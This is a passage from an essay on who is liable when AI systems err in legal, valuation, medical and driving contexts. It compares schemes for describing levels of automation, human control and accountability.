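Three years after *Mata*, lawyers no longer had an excuse for failing to check AI's work. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (February 2026), a federal appeals court in New Orleans ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for using AI to draft much of a brief without checking it properly. The judges indicated that they would have been more lenient if she had been frank with them.

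These penalties mostly discipline the lawyer rather than compensate the client. A client seeking compensation must show that his lawyer's mistake caused him a loss. Mata could hardly have shown this, because the judge dismissed his claim for being out of time, and genuine research might not have saved it. In England, solicitors' firms must carry insurance for negligence claims, but a company that offers legal advice by chatbot need not if it isn't a regulated firm. Two customers who lose money through the same bad advice may therefore have very different chances of recovering it.

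Whoever makes the binding decision in a dispute is usually not liable for getting it wrong. Judges are immune from negligence claims, and English and American law largely protect arbitrators as well. Even if the American Arbitration Association says its human arbitrator is ultimately responsible for catching the AI arbitrator's mistakes, a party who loses because of a missed mistake generally cannot sue that arbitrator for damages and can only ask a court to set the award aside, on fairly narrow grounds.

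### How wrong a valuation can be

English courts accept that competent valuers disagree, so they allow a margin around the figure the court finds correct. In *Singer & Friedlander v John D Wood* (1977), the judge put it at 10% either way, or 15% in exceptional cases. In *K/S Lincoln v CB Richard Ellis Hotels* (2010), the court suggested 5% for a standard house, 10% for a one-off property, and 15% for one with exceptional features. For a standard house with a correct value of £300,000, the 5% margin runs from £285,000 to £315,000.

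If a valuation falls within the margin around the correct figure, a negligence claim usually fails, even if the valuer's method was poor. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the correct figure, which judges have to choose from the evidence of opposing experts. In *Titan Europe v Colliers* (2015), a firm had valued a commercial property in Germany at €135 million. The trial judge found that it had been worth €103 million and awarded €32 million in damages. The Court of Appeal put the value at €118.3 million. With a 15% margin, anything up to about €136 million was acceptable, so the firm owed nothing.

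An automated valuation model (AVM) that is right on average can still often miss the same margins. Suppose such a model has a forecast standard deviation (FSD), the spread of its errors against sale prices, of 8%, and its errors follow a normal distribution. A 10% error is then 1.25 standard deviations, and about 21% of estimates miss by more than that.

But a court compares a valuation with market value, and some of the FSD comes from scatter in the sale prices. With the independent 6% scatter assumed earlier, the model's own spread is about 5.3% (the square root of 8² − 6²). The next table shows the share of estimates outside each margin for both the 8% FSD and the 5.3% spread.

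| Margin | Measured against sale prices | Measured against market value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53% | 34% |
| 10% | 21% | 6% |
| 15% | 6% | 0.5% |

Automated valuation models (AVMs) work best on standard houses, which are also the properties subject to the 5% margin. Even on the more lenient measure, about a third of this model's estimates would fall outside that margin. Nobody knows how often human valuers' estimates do, because few valuations are tested in court.

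Negligence depends on how somebody behaved, so a wrong result does not prove it by itself. A careful person using a sound method will sometimes be wrong. Even when a human valuation falls outside the accepted margin of error, the lender has to show that the valuer was careless, although a large error will usually call for an explanation.

With an automated valuation model, the careless act may have happened long before the valuation. The provider might have kept selling a model after tests showed that it overvalued flats, or the lender might have used it for a type of house its own policy excluded. If a provider warned its customers to expect 21% of estimates to miss sale prices by more than 10%, and 21% do, it has delivered what it promised.

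When a valuer signs the estimate, it becomes her opinion, and a court would probably judge it by the margins of error allowed to human valuers. If she signs 1,000 of this automated valuation model's estimates without correcting any, she should expect about 60 to be more than 10% above or below market value, with about 30 of those too high. Very few will lead to claims against her, because a lender loses money only if the borrower stops paying and the house sells for less than the debt. But by signing, she takes on a risk that customers bear themselves when they use the model without a valuer.

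The law limits a valuer's liability for a wrong valuation. In *South Australia Asset Management Corporation v York Montague* (1996), the House of Lords held that a valuer who supplies information for a loan is not responsible for a later fall in the market. Suppose a valuer puts a house at £300,000 when it is worth £250,000, and the bank lends £270,000. Prices then fall, and the bank sells the house for only £190,000. The bank has lost £80,000 but can recover at most £50,000, the amount of the overvaluation.

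Home buyers can lose the chance to claim compensation when a lender stops using valuers. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor working for a lender failed to notice that somebody had removed the supports beneath a chimney, which later fell through the roof. The House of Lords held that he owed a duty of care to the buyer as well, because he knew she would probably rely on his report instead of paying for her own. An automated valuation model (AVM) would not have detected the missing supports either, but without a surveyor the buyer would have had nobody obvious to sue, and she might not have known that nobody had inspected the house.

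### Who carries the risk of an AVM

RICS consulted the industry about AVMs in 2021 and reported in April 2022 that it was unclear whether anyone accepted liability for the results, how much liability they accepted, and who carried the risk. It was also unclear which AVMs firms were using within professional standards. Firms regulated by RICS must have professional indemnity insurance, which pays when a client successfully claims for careless work. But a technology company may supply the AVM to a valuation firm, which supplies the figure to a bank, and RICS wanted all three to know who carried the risk.

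People in the industry feared that insurers were only reacting to the growth of AVMs. RICS was also concerned about individual professionals who sign off large numbers of valuations in a short time. It thought that an AVM should be as defensible in court as a traditional valuation. A valuer can explain why she chose one comparable sale over another, but a complicated model may be harder to defend.

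The 2025 Red Book separates the bare output of an automated valuation model from a valuation, so a client can at least ask which one it is buying. Since March 2026, a RICS professional standard has also required surveyors to judge and record whether they can rely on AI output that materially affects their work, and to tell clients in writing beforehand that they intend to use AI. These records and notices make it easier to work out afterwards who was responsible.

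How technology companies and valuation firms share a loss still depends on their contracts. In April 2026, Graham and Xiong listed legal liability among the risks of AI in commercial valuation and urged professional bodies to define who is accountable for its use. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A firm that adopts a new tool without reading its renewed policy could find that it has no cover for the tool's mistakes.

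### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. The directive replaces rules from 1985, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It will cover products that makers put on the market after that date. Free open-source software developed outside a business is exempt.

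An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts will be able to order a maker to disclose relevant evidence and, if it refuses, presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove. A maker that controls a product's updates can be liable for defects that an update introduces later, including in software a hospital has already bought.

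The directive does not distinguish between assistive and autonomous software. A patient could bring a claim over a program that only advised her doctor, though the maker may argue that the doctor's decision caused the injury.

Whether someone can claim under the directive depends more on the kind of harm than on the level of automation. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to most private property, and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, and companies cannot claim under it. So a patient whose cancer the software missed may have a claim. The directive gives no claim to a bank that lent too much because of an AVM, a family that overpaid for a house, or a roofer whose software wrote a faulty claim form. They have to rely on negligence or contract. The European Commission had proposed a second directive to make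 fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### A statute for self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 specifies in advance who is responsible. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it as able to do so safely and lawfully. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", then answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", usually cannot be prosecuted for what the car does while driving itself, such as running a red light.

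Despite this protection, the user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and must take over when the car gives proper warning. If she doesn't take over, she becomes responsible again once the time allowed has run out. The Act's test is whether the car can travel without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, rather than which SAE level it meets.

An earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, sets most of the rules on compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, then tries to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. An injured cyclist therefore doesn't have to spend years finding out whether a sensor or the software was to blame. The government plans to have the full authorisation system running in the second half of 2027.

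Medicine could borrow parts of the liability rules for self-driving cars. A government might authorise software to report normal chest X-rays, make its supplier liable for those reports, and exempt radiologists from liability for X-rays they never see. But harm from a car crash is easier to trace, because the crash is obvious and most people hit by a car were healthy beforehand. A missed tumour may come to light two years later in someone who was already ill, and the insurer would still have to decide how much of the harm the software caused. Valuation is harder still, because a house may sell for less than its estimate simply because interest rates changed.

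### The moral crumple zone

The British Act protects the person in the driving seat from the kind of blame that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

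One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close. Operators misread the situation, and early accounts blamed them heavily. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. In both cases, people made mistakes that the system's design had made likely.

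Her argument applies only when a person had little real chance of preventing the harm and takes blame that belongs partly to someone else. The lawyers who cited cases invented by ChatGPT don't meet the first condition. LoDuca was responsible because he could have looked up the citations before he signed and didn't.

The radiology experiments give mixed support to Elish's description. Mock jurors were harshest on the radiologist when the AI had found the bleeding and she had overruled it, but in that case the AI had worked, so she wasn't taking the blame for its failure. When the AI had missed the bleeding too, they were no harsher than when there was no AI. Jurors judged only the radiologist, so the experiment cannot show whether they would also have blamed the software's maker. A radiologist who has four minutes for each report fits Elish's description much better than the one in the experiment,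 because her employer has set a pace at which she will probably miss some of the software's errors.

Employers' liability and insurance soften the effect. A hospital or its insurer may pay the whole award, so the person blamed often doesn't bear the financial loss. She may still face a disciplinary hearing and be named in the newspaper. Elish was concerned with this moral blame, which insurance doesn't cover, as well as with damages.

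The maker of IDx-DR volunteered to take responsibility for results that no doctor had reviewed. Utah's prescription pilot could instead leave liability with the named prescriber, who may never have considered the case once the software works alone. An injured patient would find the doctor's name first on the prescription, and the state's promise not to discipline doctors merely for being named doesn't by itself prevent the patient from suing.

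## Describing a system by more than one number

A hospital may know a product's level of automation without knowing who is liable for its mistakes or how long anyone has to catch them. Since 2020, researchers have proposed several fuller descriptions. These add different information because the researchers disagree about what is wrong with the single number.

### Control as a second axis

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the idea that more automation must mean less human control. He thinks the ten levels and the driving standard both taught designers to pick a point on a line between human control and automation. He uses two axes instead, one for how much the computer does and one for how much control a person has. A phone camera is high on both. It sets the focus and exposure and corrects for a shaking hand, but the user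 decides what to photograph and when, and can tap on a face to correct the focus. An airbag is high only on automation, because nobody has time to intervene, and a piano is high only on control, because people want to play it themselves.

His medical example is a device that gives pain relief after surgery, which designers could build in four ways.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
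| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lockout of 6–10 minutes and a cap on the total prevent an overdose | The patient squeezes a trigger, software chooses a safe dose, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of pumps |
| Low human control | A drip delivers a fixed amount | Software sets the dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |

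The sensors on the pump without a trigger cannot measure how much pain the patient feels, which is important information. Both pumps in the right-hand column would rank high on the ten-level scale because they choose the dose, so their ranks would not show the difference that the patient notices most.

The control axis is vague, though. With the simple trigger, the patient influences both when she gets the drug and how much. With the more automated one, she still decides when to ask, but the software chooses the amount. Shneiderman rates her control as high in both cases, although she has less of it in the second. The rating also depends on whose control is measured. In a remortgage, the lender may have a lot of control over an automated valuation model (AVM) and the homeowner none. Shneiderman leaves objective measures of control and autonomy to future research, so two designers could rate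 control over the same pump differently.

Shneiderman warns against too much automation or too much human control, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls over-automation and over-control. Boeing's 737 MAX is an example of over-automation, since its flight software relied on a single sensor and the manual did not mention the software. To prevent over-control, aircraft have interlocks that stop pilots from reversing the engines' thrust until the landing gear registers the ground. Shneiderman also thinks that medical, legal and financial decisions may leave time to reflect or consult a colleague. Neither axis measures that time, so a radiologist with four minutes per report and one with an hour could occupy the same point.

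### Twenty kinds of authority

Doshi and Moore (2025), in *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor*, describe a task along eight dimensions. (They use "tensor" to mean a table with more than two dimensions.) The dimensions are how well defined the task is, how well defined its output is, whether the AI replaces or complements a person's effort, whether the work is digital or physical, how much checking it needs, who has the authority to decide, how customised the AI is, and what kind of person is using it.

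For authority, they list twenty types. Either a person or the AI holds the decision, and the other party can contribute in ten ways.

| What the other party does | Number if a person decides | Number if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Offers many options | 10 | 1 |
| Offers a few options | 9 | 2 |
| Offers one option | 8 | 3 |
| Must approve the decision | 7 | 4 |
| Can veto the decision | 6 | 5 |
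| Always gets a report | 5 | 6 |
| Gets a report on request | 4 | 7 |
| Gets a report if the decision-maker chooses | 3 | 8 |
| Gets no report | 2 | 9 |
| Plays no part | 1 | 10 |

In the 2000 version of the ten-level scale, levels 2 to 4 match the top three rows with a person deciding, and levels 5 to 9 match the next five rows with the AI deciding. The other half of each row is new. For example, pharmacy software that blocks a prescription because the patient is allergic to the drug can veto a doctor's decision (number 6 in the middle column). The older scale has no level for this arrangement, even though Fitts and colleagues recommended in 1951 that machines monitor people.

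Anyone using the table first has to establish who holds the decision. Suppose a radiologist approves a report that software has drafted. If she holds the decision, the software has offered her one option, and the number is 8. If the software holds it and needs her approval, the number is 4, even though she clicks the same button. In arbitration, the arbitrator legally holds the decision, because a draft award has no force until the arbitrator signs it. A company may have no such rule, so a manager could choose whichever description sounded better.

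The checking dimension is useful for professional work because it separates checking the output from checking the process. A judge can check whether a cited case exists without knowing how the lawyer found it, but a lender checking a valuation usually has to know which sales the valuer relied on and why.

Doshi and Moore use their dimensions to explain two studies that seem to conflict. In one, generative AI helped the least creative writers most, and in the other it helped the most successful entrepreneurs most. They suggest that the writers could use the AI's ideas however they liked, whereas the entrepreneurs had to judge whether its advice was sound, which favoured the more able entrepreneurs. That is plausible, but with eight dimensions, almost any two studies will differ on at least one. Doshi and Moore concede that so many continuous scales are hard to think with, and offer smaller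 tables built from one or two of them. Their eight dimensions leave out fallback and liability.

### The user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) keep a single scale but define its five levels by what the user does. They illustrate each level with the same request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

| Level and role | What happens | Control the user must have |
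|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | Starting or approving each action |
| 2. Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can edit anything the agent writes | Taking over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks which topics to explore further | Giving detailed feedback |
| 4. Approver | The agent works alone, but asks for a password or confirmation of the report's format | Approving consequential actions |
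| 5. Observer | The agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only watch its log | An emergency off switch |

The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level. Feng and colleagues argue from this that autonomy is a design choice separate from ability, and that a very capable agent can be at level 1 if its makers have it wait for instructions. The right-hand column is probably the most useful part of their scheme, because a buyer can check it. For example, a product sold as a level 2 collaborator is not at level 2 if the user has no way to take over.

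The names of the roles are easy to misread. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scheme with an earlier one, *Levels of AGI* by Morris and colleagues. The earlier scheme also has a "consultant", but there the consultant is the AI rather than the user. Feng's "approver" approves only risky steps and sees the agent's work when the agent gets stuck. Garfield's clients approve every document, which is a level 1 control, but the software plans and drafts at level 3 or 4.

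The "user" here is whoever makes the request, and can be another AI agent. Garfield's user is the client, so the scale does not cover the solicitors who answer to the regulator. In a retinal screening, the user is presumably the clinic's staff, and the patient has no role. Feng and colleagues recognise that an approver may lose interest and approve everything, but leave the remedy as an open question.

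Other writers have since built on the five levels. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds a second scale for how much an agent is able to do, and treats reversibility as a property of the action. For example, a surgeon's approval does not make a cut easier to undo. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses a different scheme, ranking the autonomy an organisation allows by how much accountability the organisation is willing to accept.

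*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) gives an agent four scores between 0 and 1. They measure how independently it forms beliefs, how far it acts outside human approval, how far its goals diverge from its supervisor's, and how much unsupervised contact it has with other agents. The paper's analysis multiplies the first two, so an agent that scores 0.2 for beliefs and 0.9 for actions gets the same product, 0.18, as one that scores 0.6 and 0.3. The first agent seldom waits for approval and the second usually does, so combining the scores can hide what a supervisor most needs to know.

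### Tracking a system as it changes

All these schemes describe a system at one moment. In *Towards Adaptive Categories* (2025), Engin and Hand propose measuring it repeatedly, an approach they call dimensional governance. They would track who has the authority to decide, how independently the system operates, and how responsibility is shared, including whether people can contest a result and get redress. Regulators would set thresholds for these measures and adjust the thresholds as evidence accumulated, much as a bank changes the credit score it requires when the economy weakens.

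One threshold is the point where people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples. Another is the point where a system stops advising and starts deciding. The outcome of the SCHUFA case depended on a threshold like the second.

Engin and Hand suggest that a hospital with diagnostic software record how often clinicians override it. A falling rate could mean that the software has quietly gained authority or that it has improved. To tell which, the hospital would also need to know how often the software is wrong. Suppose radiologists change 10 of the software's 1,000 drafts, and a separate check finds serious mistakes in 50 of them. Even if all ten changes corrected serious mistakes, the radiologists left at least 40 faulty drafts uncorrected.

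Engin and Hand accept that nobody yet has validated measures of authority, autonomy or accountability, but they point out that governments also rely on constructed measures such as inflation and gross domestic product. However, a hospital reporting its own override rate has some interest in the result, whereas the statisticians who compile inflation figures do not set the prices.

### Three systems on one table

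The next table combines parts of these proposals with the earlier questions about power and liability. It covers IDx-DR, the retinal screening system; Garfield, the small-debt service; and a British remortgage in which the lender relies on an AVM alone. The remortgage column follows the process Downie and Robson described in 2009, so lenders today may do some things differently.

| | Retinal screening | Small debt | Remortgage |
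|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest of the ten levels | 7 for the result | 5 for each document | 7 for the value |
| Stages automated | Analysis and choice; staff take the photographs and arrange referrals | Analysis, drafting and filing; the client supplies the evidence and approves each step | All four, for the valuation |
| Operating conditions | Adults of 22 or over with diabetes, no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, no pregnancy and no listed eye problems | Business debts of up to £10,000 in England and Wales | Properties and loans within the lender's policy, with a good enough confidence score |
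| Fallback | No result, and an ordinary eye examination | A barrister at trial; unknown if a case outgrows the service | A valuer |
| Reviewer | An eye specialist after a positive result, nobody after a negative one | The client; unknown how many documents a solicitor checks | Nobody |
| Time for review | Unknown after a positive result, none after a negative one | Unknown | None |
| Who adopts the result | No doctor adopts a negative one | The client, for each document | Nobody, as an opinion of value |
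| Who can reverse it | A specialist, if the patient sees one | The client beforehand, the court afterwards | The lender, by ordering a valuation |
| Who is liable | The maker, for how the system performs; perhaps the clinic, for misuse | The firm, if negligent; any cap on its liability is unknown | Unknown without the lender's contract with the AVM provider |
| How the affected person can challenge it | Ask for an ordinary eye examination | The client can complain to the firm, and the debtor can defend the claim | Unknown |

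The screening and the remortgage are at the same level and have similar entries in the rows on operating conditions and fallback. Both systems handle ordinary cases alone and pass others to a professional. They differ in the lower rows. A screening patient knows that somebody photographed her eyes, and the system's maker has publicly accepted liability for its performance. A homeowner may never learn that the lender used an AVM, and it is unclear whom she could hold responsible.

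Suppose a borrower's house is worth £300,000 and she wants to borrow £180,000, or 60% of its value. The lender offers its lowest rate on loans of up to 60%. If the automated valuation model (AVM) values the house at £290,000, the loan is 62% of the estimate, and she pays a higher rate for years. No valuer sees the case, because the loan is well within the 75% limit in the lender's policy. The fallback to a valuer protects the lender against estimates it distrusts, but it does not help a borrower whose estimate is slightly too low, and she cannot dispute the estimate because she has never seen it.

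Garfield is at a lower level, and more people are involved. In a recent case, Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, used the service to pursue a hospitality business for £7,000. The business hired solicitors and made a counterclaim. Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026) reports that no lawyer handled her side of the case before trial, including the witness statements. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reports that Garfield instructed a barrister shortly before the hearing in May 2026, and that the judge awarded her the £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim. She paid Garfield about £400.

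The barrister told Legal Cheek that the documents were more than sufficient for the trial. One win cannot show how often the software makes mistakes, and a lawyer who arrives that late has little chance to repair a weak witness statement. But the business being sued could put its side to a judge before anyone ordered it to pay, which is a much stronger challenge than the homeowner has. The court provides this protection, which would be the same if Garfield's software ran at level 7.

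The reviewer's row also distinguishes Garfield from LawFairy, which might have the same level. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised LawFairy, which analyses visa eligibility and routes to citizenship entirely through AI. A freelancer using Garfield knows whether she did the work on her invoice, but a visa applicant probably cannot tell whether LawFairy has chosen the right route, and she could lose the right to stay in the country if it makes a mistake.

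### The cost of a longer description

Nobody can rank the three columns from best to worst without deciding which rows matter most. A patients' group might give priority to the right to challenge a result, and an insurer to liability. Ranking quickly becomes harder as descriptions get longer. If seven of Doshi and Moore's dimensions had only two positions each, combining them with the twenty kinds of authority would give 2,560 possible descriptions. Most would never occur in practice, but a regulator could not write a rule for each of the rest.

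Rules also need cut-offs. If a law required a licence for any system above a certain level, lawyers would argue about one boundary. A law based on ten rows would need a boundary for each and a way to combine them. Engin and Hand propose moving the boundaries as evidence accumulates, which creates a further problem for a company that has to plan a product years ahead. They recognise that rules can change too often, and suggest that firms could rely on a published process for changing them, which would give firms some assurance, but less than a fixed rule would.

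The rows of a long description can also go out of date at different times. When Garfield launched, it was considering small claims over housing disrepair as its next area, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Adding these claims would change the operating conditions and what the client can check, because a tenant complaining of damp has different evidence from a freelancer with an invoice. A lender could change the remortgage column in an afternoon by editing its policy.

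Feng and colleagues want an outside body to certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings change. Their proposed test starts with the agent working alone and adds help from a user until it succeeds, which can take five rounds for each version. The test also partly measures ability, although they argue for keeping autonomy and ability separate, so an agent built to run alone would miss level 5 if it was bad at its job. If certifying one number takes this much work, few companies will keep ten rows up to date unless a customer or a regulator insists.

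### The case for a simple scale

A driver who has learned what the levels mean can use a number on the dashboard to check whether he may look away from the road, but he can't stop to read a table while driving. Members of the public can similarly use the Australian Property Institute's four levels of assurance to see that they shouldn't rely on a free online estimate in a divorce.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the SAE levels of driving automation as proof that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. That seems right for industry practice, since carmakers everywhere use the levels, but the legal evidence is more mixed. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the test is whether somebody has to monitor the car, not which SAE level it meets. Parliament evidently wanted a simple test, but it chose a decisive question rather than a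 number that summarises several things.

Regulators who clear medical devices have a similar need, because no agency could weigh ten rows for each of the thousands of devices it handles. An agency could instead ask whether a clinician checks each result before it affects a patient. If the maker answered no, it would have to test the software without a clinician, as the investigators did in the main trial of IDx-DR. If it answered yes, it would have to show that clinicians catch the software's mistakes in the time they will have in practice.
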